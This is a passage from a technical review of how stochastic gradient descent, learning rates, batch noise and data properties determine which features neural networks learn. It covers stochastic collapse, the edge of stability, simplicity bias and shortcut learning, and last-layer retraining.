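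The second phase can be long. In a two-layer diagonal linear network, it takes a number of steps proportional to b/η², so halving the learning rate makes it four times as long. The bound grows very quickly with depth because its exponent doubles with each added layer. The length of this phase matters for large models, which often see each example only once or twice. There is evidence that batch noise has little effect in single-pass training.

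Beneventano and colleagues tested the theory on networks with 15 inputs. The target was either the sum of five of those inputs or the sine of that sum. All the networks reached similar losses. With full-batch training, the first-layer weights on the ten irrelevant inputs shrank for a while and then stopped. With SGD they kept shrinking, at a speed roughly proportional to η/b. They also kept shrinking when full-batch training included a penalty on large weights. The second and third layers showed no comparable pattern.

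These data favoured the theory because every input appeared twice, with a small random number added to one label and subtracted from the other. No network could fit both labels, so the noise never died out. The experiment is therefore a good test of the mechanism, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is on ordinary data.

On MNIST, smaller batches made the relevant region stand out more clearly, but test losses were comparable across batch sizes. The blank corner pixels give their weights no gradient at any batch size, so SGD leaves those weights at their random initial values, and only an explicit penalty removes them.

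For CIFAR-10, nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant. Beneventano and colleagues took a convolutional network that already classified the images with 93% accuracy, froze it, and trained a small three-layer network on its 512 final activations. They first trained the small network with a strong penalty on large weights and treated the directions that survived as the true support. Nine directions were enough for the ten classes. They report that SGD identifies the support here too. However, this test compares SGD with the penalty rather than with an independently known answer, and the inputs are another network's activations, not pixels.

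The theory is weakest for networks with ReLU neurons. Each of these neurons is active on only some of the examples, and its weight on an irrelevant input can grow because that input may correlate with the network's errors on those examples, even if it is irrelevant overall. In the ReLU experiments, some neurons lost their weights on irrelevant inputs and others did not. The proof for ReLU networks requires a penalty on large weights and covers full-batch training as well as SGD, so in that case the penalty removes the weights on irrelevant inputs without any mini-batch noise.

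### How large steps sustain the noise

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) show that a large learning rate can sustain noise even with clean labels, much as contradictory labels do. They rewrite SGD as full-batch gradient descent with random errors added to the labels at every step. The variance of these errors is proportional to the training loss, so the noise normally fades as the network fits the data. But if the steps are large enough, the weights jump back and forth across a valley in the loss. The loss then levels off well above zero, which keeps the noise going until the learning rate is lowered.

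They first tested this on diagonal linear networks with 200 inputs, 20 of which mattered, and 80 training examples. They used large steps for the first 10%, 30% or 50% of training, then smaller ones. Longer periods of large steps produced sparser solutions and lower test error, although the training loss barely moved during those periods. SGD with small steps did not have this effect. Full-batch training with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution either, so both the noise and the large steps matter in this model.

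The same pattern appeared in deep image classifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet with batches of 256. They measured the average share of non-zero activations at a layer in the middle of the network and another near the end, counting each group of nearly identical activations once. At the later layer, this share was typically 50% to 60% with small steps and 10% to 20% with large ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones.

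Andriushchenko and colleagues say it is not yet known whether sparser features cause the lower error. The deep-network comparison varied the step size, not the noise, so it can't separate batch noise from other effects of large steps. The measure counts how many activation patterns a network uses but doesn't identify the image properties they represent, so a network with few active patterns could still rely on the grass behind the cow.

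### Features too weak to survive

Noise can also stop a network from learning a feature. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from two kinds of state that SGD can't leave. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its nonlinear function maps zero to zero, the neuron never receives a gradient. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In either case, the network behaves like one with fewer neurons.

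Near such a state, the noise shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so its effects compound like the 10% changes at the start of this section. Suppose the average gradient makes a small weight grow at a rate μ, while noise changes it by random percentages whose variance per unit of time is ζ². The weight's typical growth rate is then μ − ζ²/2. If ζ² is greater than 2μ, the weight usually shrinks towards zero, even though the average gradient pushes it away. SGD can therefore settle at a point that isn't a local minimum of the training loss.

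Chen and colleagues apply this to the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues. Without noise, that network eventually learns every feature with a positive strength σ, because a small response s grows at a rate of 2σ. With noise, the typical growth rate of a small s is

2σ − ηζ²

where ζ now stands for the amplitude of the gradient noise. If σ is below ηζ²/2, the network never learns the feature, however long it trains at that learning rate.

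The earlier example had a strong feature with σ = 1 and a weak one with σ = 0.25. If ηζ² = 0.6, the strong feature's initial growth rate falls from 2 to 1.4. The weak feature's rate falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so it shrinks instead of growing. This is neglect in the strict sense, because the feature predicts the output and the network could represent it. Here noise changes the function the network computes, whereas in the uvx example it only changed how the weights were arranged.

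Lowering the learning rate later lets the weak feature grow again, but it takes longer to recover the closer it has come to zero. In training without noise, the feature is half learned after 11 units of time if it starts at 0.001, and after 25 if it starts at one millionth. Training can therefore end before the feature recovers.

In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, removing the weakest apparent features improved performance on new data, because those features were mostly noise in the training labels. The threshold depends only on a feature's strength, so a real but weak feature would disappear too. The calculation also assumes uncorrelated inputs, gradient noise with a convenient structure, and initial weights that already line up with the features.

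Their experiments on deep networks measured neurons rather than input features. They trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and counted the neurons that were neither close to zero nor near-copies of others. Higher learning rates generally left fewer of these neurons. Training loss and test accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 steps, but continuing longer at the high learning rate further reduced the number of distinct neurons and led to higher accuracy once the rate was lowered. Changing the batch size had irregular effects, which are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, where η/b sets the strength of the noise.

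### Curvature and the limit of stability

Batch noise also affects how sharply the loss can curve before training becomes unstable. For a single weight w with loss λw²/2, where λ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the weight overshoots zero by more at every step. In a network, λ corresponds to the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, which researchers call the sharpness.

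Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that in full-batch training the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. They called this the edge of stability. In mini-batch training the sharpness levels off below 2/η, at lower values for smaller batches. This fits an old observation that small batches lead to flatter (less sharp) solutions.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a quantity that does reach 2/η in mini-batch training, which they call batch sharpness. It is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on those with larger gradients. In image classifiers of several architectures, it settled near 2/η for all the batch sizes and learning rates they tried.

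The best evidence that batch sharpness sets the limit comes from changing the batch size partway through training. When Andreyev and Beneventano switched to smaller batches, the loss spiked and the network then settled in a flatter region. The ordinary sharpness stayed below 2/η throughout, so if it set the limit, the switch should not have had this effect.

They did not explain why the ordinary sharpness settles where it does. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes an answer. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, lowers the limit further. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that with small batches, batch sharpness levels off at 2(1 − β)/η, where β is the fraction carried over. With the common choice β = 0.9, that is a tenth of the limit without momentum.

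Andreyev and Beneventano did not get this effect by adding random noise to full-batch gradients. Even when the noise had the same variance for each weight as SGD's, the sharpness did not level off well below 2/η. Mini-batches differ in their curvature as well as their gradients, and added noise reproduces only the differences in gradients. This is a problem for much of the theory, including the models of sparse features and stochastic collapse above, because it replaces SGD with a smooth process plus random noise. Such models may still be right about why weak features shrink, but Andreyev and Beneventano argue that the models can't predict where SGD ends up.

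Their experiments cover only image classification. They also list as an open question how this stability limit affects the features a network learns.

### Does SGD prefer flat solutions?

SGD does not always favour flat solutions, though results like these have encouraged that view. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives an exactly solvable counterexample. When the learning rate η is small, SGD approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. Among solutions with the same loss, it therefore favours the one with the smallest batch gradients. The same rule applies to the uvx example, where the squared gradient is g²(u² + v²), which is smallest when both weights are zero.

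The solution with the smallest gradients is not always the flattest. Xu and colleagues study a deep linear network with several outputs and noisy labels, and measure sharpness as the total curvature over all directions. If all outputs are equally noisy, the solution with the smallest gradients is also the flattest. If one output is much noisier than the others, SGD makes that output less sensitive to changes in the weights and others more sensitive, and the solution becomes sharper. In their simplest example, with two outputs and a very deep network, their formula gives a sharpness about three times the minimum when the noise on one output is ten times as large as on the other, and about 25 times the minimum when it is a hundred times as large.

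When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch training, the sharpening stopped, which confirms that batch noise caused it. Small nonlinear networks, including transformers (the architecture behind language models), also reached sharper solutions when the label noise was more uneven. Xu and colleagues suggest that text has very uneven noise, since words like "the" are much easier to predict than most nouns and verbs.

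This is compatible with the stability results. The edge of stochastic stability limits curvature when the steps are large, whereas the solvable model assumes small steps and stable training, and describes which solutions SGD tends toward below that limit. But "SGD prefers flat solutions" is not a reliable rule for predicting what a network will learn, because in this model the preference depends on the noise in the data.

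### Which examples benefit at the edge

A limit on curvature can also change which parts of the data a network learns first. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network to tell cars from trucks and tracked four groups of 50 images among 10,000. The groups were typical images, images that resembled both classes, typical images with the wrong label, and typical images altered to exaggerate the average difference between cars and trucks, which made them outliers.

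When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split each run into two copies. One kept the same learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability. The other used half the learning rate, which doubled the limit on sharpness and moved that copy away from the edge. They compared the copies after equal amounts of training, measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate. Staying at the edge sped up learning on the outliers and the mislabelled images, and slowed it on the typical and ambiguous ones.

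Kwag and colleagues explain this by how the weights oscillate at the edge. The oscillations run along the most sharply curved direction and push the network towards flatter regions. A group of examples benefits if its combined gradient lines up with that direction and stays large. To test the first condition, they placed the outliers just as far from the typical images as before, but moved each in its own random direction. The advantage largely disappeared, so the outliers had to be unusual in the same way to benefit.

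To test the second condition, they switched from squared error to cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, an example's gradient shrinks once the network classifies it confidently. The outliers lost their advantage after the switch, and only the mislabelled images still benefited.

The outliers share a direction in input space, which counts as a feature. The result suggests that the learning rate can affect how quickly a network learns a feature that is prominent in only a few unusual examples. But which group benefits depends on the data. With cats and dogs, the ambiguous images benefited until the researchers made the outliers more extreme. On a larger image collection, the outliers benefited with two or three classes but not with five or ten.

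Most of these experiments used full-batch training, so sampling noise can't have caused the effect. In one check, SGD with batches of 128 also favoured the outliers, but Kwag and colleagues have not extended their theory to mini-batches.

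## Which features win, and what becomes of the others?

The theory so far suggests that a network will come to rely on features that correlate strongly with the label from the first steps of training. Testing this requires knowing which features the data contain and how well each one predicts the label. That is rarely possible with ordinary photographs, so researchers have built artificial datasets in which they control every feature.

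### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on subsets of these images. To test what a network represents, they froze its weights and trained a linear classifier, or decoder, to recover a feature from the activations of one layer. If the decoder beats chance, the layer contains information about the feature, but the network may not use it.

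Decoders could recover colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of an untrained, randomly initialised network, with colour the easiest to recover and texture the hardest. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. When the features were colour and shape, the trained AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When they were shape and texture, it represented shape better than texture. In some layers, the feature it represented less well was even harder to decode than before training, although that feature predicted every label.

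So the networks relied more on whichever feature was easier to decode before training. This is plausibly because a feature that is linearly present in the random activations already correlates with the label, so later layers can start using it immediately.

A network can also prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on lists of 32 binary numbers. The first 16 numbers encoded an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other 16 encoded a hard feature based on XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the network learned it from 256 examples when the easy feature was no better than chance. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network preferred it. Training used full-batch gradient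 descent, so batch noise did not cause this preference.

They also compared the internal activations of different networks. Two networks that had learned the easy feature had more similar activations than two that had learned the hard one. A network trained to report both features looked much like one that used only the easy feature. Someone who compares networks by the overall similarity of their activations could therefore miss a hard feature that one of them has learned.

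### A digit above a car

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) treats a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to classify as accurately as the feature allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one threshold is enough. If the labels alternate across five slabs, the boundary needs four thresholds.

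One dataset had 50 inputs, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One input was of the simple kind and the other 49 were five-slab inputs. To test what a trained network relied on, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some inputs between examples, so that those inputs no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple input reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 five-slab inputs at once left its predictions unchanged and its output scores almost unchanged. When the simple input was removed from the training data, networks learned the five-slab inputs and reached 100% accuracy.

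Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images. Each picture had an MNIST digit in its upper half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in its lower half. A zero always appeared above a car and a one above a truck. Four standard image classifiers learned to separate the classes perfectly without using the photographs. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn. They also searched for a single small change to the pixels that would make another of the classifiers, DenseNet, misclassify many images. The change they found lay almost entirely in the digit.

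These networks were perfectly accurate on data of the same kind, but those in a further experiment were not. Shah and colleagues made the simple input only 95% predictive and added seven-slab inputs that were 100% predictive. The networks still relied only on the simple input and scored about 95% on new data. They scored at least 98% on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that didn't generalize to new examples. Varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and penalty on large weights did not solve the problem.

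Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network with one linear input, one three-slab input and many irrelevant ones. After a constant number of steps, the weights on the linear input are larger than those on the slab input by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, and the test error is already close to zero. The theorem uses hinge loss, under which an example contributes no gradient once the network classifies it with enough margin, so little gradient is then left for learning the slab input.

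### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties of a feature. Predictivity is the probability that the feature gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Their artificial data contained a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, both of them random numbers whose sign tended to match the label. They combined the two into an input with 100 entries,

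x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length one, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. A larger α makes a feature more available without making it more predictive. They also varied availability by passing a feature through layers of a random nonlinear network, so that it was harder to recover.

Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because it carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data and called any excess reliance "shortcut bias". When both features were 90% predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the shortcut even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks had more bias, as did networks with nonlinear neurons, while linear networks were nearly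 unbiased.

That last finding differs from the cow and camel example, in which a linear model relied mostly on the larger cue, because the training data are different. The cow and camel cues always agree in training, so many solutions fit perfectly, and the scale of the cues can affect which one training reaches. In these experiments, the two features often disagree, and no solution fits every example. A linear model then has one best solution, which makes the same predictions whatever the scale of the features. If training lasts long enough, the model reaches that solution regardless of availability.

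A nonlinear network behaves differently even when the features disagree. Hermann and colleagues used several approximations to analyse a very wide two-layer ReLU network in the lazy regime. They found that it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, where μ is the distance of the feature's average from zero within each class and increases with predictivity. A 90% predictive feature has μ = 1.28 and an 85% predictive one has μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature has the greater influence once its α is about 1.24 times as large. For a 60% predictive feature, α must be more than 5 times as large. But the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the result predicts the direction of the bias better than its size. Their experiments with an 85% predictive shortcut used an α ratio of 64.

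*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar rule for the start of training. The network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is now how often the shortcut accompanies the right label. At α = 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature to be learned faster.

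Hermann and colleagues also found these effects in images. They trained the classifier ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. Enlarging the circle made the network rely on it more, even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. This may help explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which typically fill more of a photograph than the object does.

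They then used Waterbirds, a standard dataset of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The more often the background matched the label in training, the less accurate the network was on birds with the wrong background, and its accuracy fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on these birds. This is good evidence that availability matters in more realistic images too, because they could compare different versions of the background at the same level of predictivity.

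Availability is harder to measure outside such controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure based on the network's initial gradients. However, a shortcut's score rises with its correlation with the true label, so the measure does not separate availability from predictivity. On Waterbirds with several shortcuts, the measure also failed to detect one that the network learned later than the others.

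### Newer image classifiers

Most of the networks in these experiments are old by current standards. A newer study concerns a well-known claim about ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks, then the usual design for images, classify ImageNet objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape. They used pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of an aeroplane filled with the texture of a clock.

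Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the texture in such pictures also filled the background and still contained fragments of shape. They weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs, instead of making cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28% when the pictures were cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces shuffled, which destroys local shape. Twenty human participants kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

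Newer networks came closer to the human result. ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, and ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network, kept 65%. CLIP, a transformer that learns from images paired with text, matched the participants at 76%. But EfficientNet kept only 24% despite its modern recipe. Burgert and colleagues caution that some modern recipes alter training images in ways that resemble their tests. A network might do well because it was trained on similar damage rather than because it relies less on local shape.

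The favoured feature also changed with the data, so it is too general to say that networks prefer texture or that they prefer shape. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same basic recipe on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. The network relied most on shape in the photographs, and unusually heavily on colour in the medical images and on texture in the aerial and satellite images.

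### A shortcut next to XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how a simple feature can crowd out a complex one in a nonlinear network. Each example has d inputs, all +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two inputs differ, so the core feature is XOR. The third input, x₃, is the shortcut, and it equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so a small λ means a strong correlation. The other inputs are random. Examples in which x₃ equals the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

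The network has two layers of weights and ReLU neurons. SGD trains both layers at once with cross-entropy loss, using a fresh batch of examples at every step. Margalit Glasgow had proved that such a network can learn XOR from about d examples, up to powers of log d, when the data contain no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar study what happens with about the same amount of data when the shortcut is present.

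At the start, the network's output is close to zero, so all examples contribute about equally to the gradient. The average product of x₃ and the label is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 when λ = 0.1, which gives the weights on x₃ a clear direction to grow. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is correlated with the label. A neuron can learn XOR only from examples in which x₁ and x₂ determine whether it is active, because otherwise its response to them is linear, and no linear function of x₁ and x₂ correlates with XOR. For a neuron with small random weights, only about 1/√d of the examples are of this kind.

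The proof divides training into phases. In the very short Phase Ia, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. In Phase Ib, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. After roughly (log log d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, the network's prediction is x₃ on almost every example.

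Phase II takes up most of training. The network grows more confident on the majority group, so those examples contribute less and less gradient, as in gradient starvation. The large weight on x₃ also determines by itself whether a neuron is active, which leaves even fewer examples from which the neuron could learn XOR. The network is confidently wrong about the minority group, so these examples produce large gradients, but there are too few of them to change the outcome.

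According to the theorem, as d grows, accuracy at the end of this phase tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. By then the network has trained on about as much data as it would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut. Its overall accuracy is about 1 − λ, which is close to 100%, so a test on similar data would hardly reveal the problem.

The result requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority group's share of the data shrinks to zero as d grows. This condition comes from Phase II, in which majority examples push the shortcut's weight up with a force of about e^(−γ), where γ is the network's typical margin (its confidence in x₃), and minority examples push it down with a force of about λ. The phase ends when γ reaches about log log d and e^(−γ) has fallen to about 1/log d, so λ must be smaller than this for the shortcut to keep growing throughout.

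The theorem also describes the network only after a specified number of steps, so it doesn't rule out that the network learns XOR later. The proof uses batches large enough to make sampling noise negligible, so this noise isn't what favours the shortcut. The proof covers only one shortcut and one core feature, whereas real data may contain many of each.

For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations but no full proof, and they call this evidence preliminary. They trained a network of ten neurons on examples with 100 inputs. When λ was large enough, the weights on the shortcut, x₃, first grew and then partly shrank as the minority examples began to counteract this growth. Around step 500, several neurons started to learn XOR. The network split into two subnetworks: neurons that learned XOR and had small weights on x₃, and neurons that kept large weights on x₃ and learned little of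 XOR. In runs with a large enough λ, the network eventually classified both groups correctly, though it still contained the shortcut.

For a single idealised neuron, they also derive how long XOR takes to catch up with the shortcut. Starting from the point where the shortcut has stopped growing, the time is

τ = log(√γ* / s₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*), with γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

where s₀ is the initial strength of the XOR feature and τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If s₀ = 0.001, τ is about 18 when 10% of the examples are in the minority group, 84 when 1% are, and 570 when 0.1% are. In this simplified model, whether a feature seems merely late or completely neglected depends on how rare the counterexamples are and how long training lasts.

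### Missing or merely unused?

Shah and colleagues showed that a network's output can be independent of a feature. The feature could still be present in the network's activations, or it could be missing from them. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary inputs, the hard feature seemed to be missing. Decoders could recover it reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones.

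Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that losing features often remain in the network. They trained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the matching background. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background the network handles worst, was only 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

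The network could recognise the birds, but its output was approximately the sum of a bird score and a background score, and the background score was often larger. Similarly, the linear model of cows and camels misclassifies a cow on sand, but would classify it correctly if the background cue were zero.

Waterbirds alone can't show that training on biased data teaches the core feature, because this network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a smaller network from random weights on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half, which they treated as the shortcut, always showed a 0 or a 1. The lower half showed an image from a harder pair of classes: the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. They then tested the network on images whose halves indicated different classes.

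When the halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three pairs. Even so, a decoder could accurately recover the lower digit or item of clothing from the network's final activations, though it recovered cars and trucks much less accurately. When the shortcut agreed with the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, decoders recovered all three core features almost as well as a network trained on the lower halves alone. So in these tests, a core feature was largely missing from the activations only when the shortcut always matched the label and was much simpler than the core feature.

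Decoders can recover some features from untrained networks, so the core feature might have been decodable before training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their results with a baseline and concluded that training had improved the feature's representation. Training can also make a network's features worse. In a ten-class version with digits above CIFAR-10 photographs, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found signs that a strong preference for the digits made the network lose useful random features it had started with.

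### Retraining the last layer

If the core feature is present but has too little weight, it should be possible to correct the network without retraining all of it. Kirichenko and colleagues do this by training a network in the usual way, then replacing its last layer, which turns the final activations into class scores. They train the new layer on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common, while the other layers stay frozen. The new layer is a linear classifier with a penalty that tends to set the weights on unhelpful activations to zero.

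The method was tested on four standard benchmarks, each time starting from a network already trained on other data. The percentages below are accuracies before and after retraining.

| Benchmark | Label | Shortcut | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
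| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of a social group | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

On Waterbirds, this was slightly better than the 91.4% of Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs a group label for every training example. Average accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, as expected when a network relies less on a shortcut that usually works.

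These results suggest that much of the feature selection in such networks happens in the last layer. This makes a network harder to explain, because someone who finds a good bird detector in its activations could wrongly conclude that the network classifies by the bird. The subnetworks in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that retraining the last layer might work by strengthening the XOR neurons and weakening the shortcut neurons.

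But some of the selection happens before the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on images with their original textures removed. On pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the entire network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%. So the earlier layers must also have contributed to the reliance on texture, at least as this test measures it.

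Last-layer retraining became popular, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as the state of the art for improving accuracy on neglected groups. Some researchers reported gains from retraining on data with the same imbalance as the original training set. That would be surprising, because the shortcut predicts the labels just as well in such data.

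Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated these gains by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. Their measurements didn't support their initial hypothesis, which was that ordinary training makes the activations for each class converge towards a single point dominated by the majority group, and that new examples are not subject to this effect.

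They also found that some methods balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each retraining example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the right answer and γ is now a setting chosen by the user. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99. The original network mostly fails on minority examples, so they receive more weight even though nobody has labelled them. But a method like this still needs some minority examples.

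Hill and colleagues' results also support the view that losing features are often present in the network. A network with only its last layer retrained did about as well on the worst group as a network trained entirely on data with the same balance as the retraining set, so imbalance in the original data had apparently done little damage to the earlier layers. The match was closest on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, retraining without group balancing never beat ordinary training. The experiments on both of these language benchmarks used BERT-Base, a 2018 model that is tiny compared with current language models, so they are weak evidence about which features survive in current models.

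Retraining the last layer can also raise accuracy on the worst group while leaving the network susceptible to spurious correlations. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found this on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*.

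## Is it SGD that selects, or the data, the architecture and the loss?

Nearly all the experiments so far used some form of gradient descent, so they can't show whether another training method would have led to different features. According to a rival explanation, the method hardly matters. If most weight settings that fit the data rely on simple features, almost any method that fits the data will arrive at such a setting.

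Counting weight settings shows why this might be true. Take a two-layer network with five inputs and ten ReLU neurons, so 60 weights, and let each weight be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose one neuron, with its six weights fixed, computes a simple function. If the other nine neurons have output weights of zero, they have no effect, and their 45 input weights can take any values. That gives 3⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10²¹, settings that compute the same function. A function that needs all ten neurons typically has only the 3.6 million settings that come from reordering them. Random weights are therefore at least 800 trillion times as likely to produce the simple function as the ten-neuron one.

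Buzaglo and colleagues turned this kind of counting into a guarantee for networks with discrete weights, and Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, and a larger network of width W and depth D is chosen at random from all those that fit the data. With n training examples, the larger network's error rate on new inputs is at most proportional to wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. If the small network is 10 wide and 2 deep and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, wdWD is 200,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. If a fraction ε of the training labels are wrong, the bound is at least about Wε, so it is useless for this network unless far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

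The guarantee also covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. In the cow and camel example, an animal detector and a background detector both classify every photograph correctly, so the theorem does not determine which one a random fit would resemble. If the background detector needs fewer neurons, the counting argument implies that a random fit is more likely to resemble it.

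### Fits found by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried random fitting in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. They report test accuracy comparable to SGD's and explain it by the volume hypothesis, the idea that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that work well on new data occupy a far larger volume than those that don't.

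The experiments were very small. According to slides by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network was LeNet, an early image classifier, with just over 10,000 weights. It had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after training on 2 to 32 examples. Guessing is impractical with many more examples, because a random labelling of 32 images has about a one in four billion chance of being right. The results were still surprising, since the same network could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images.

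For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other searches that need no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements. These also came close to SGD, but they move step by step from a starting point, so they don't directly test the volume hypothesis. A bigger weakness is that the main comparison included only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. According to the slides, SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because guessing mostly finds fits with a higher loss.

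Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had also put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce large outputs. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, the gradients of the cross-entropy loss almost vanish, and SGD stops with a decision boundary close to the data. With 16 training images of zeros and sevens, SGD from these weights averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and guessing averaged 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The scale made no difference to guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by a positive number doesn't change the predicted class.

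Peleg and Hein also started SGD from fits found by guessing, and it improved almost all of them. Making the network wider helped SGD but not guessing, so they attribute that benefit to SGD. Adding layers made guessing worse and left SGD's accuracy the same or lower. They attribute this to the architecture, but don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

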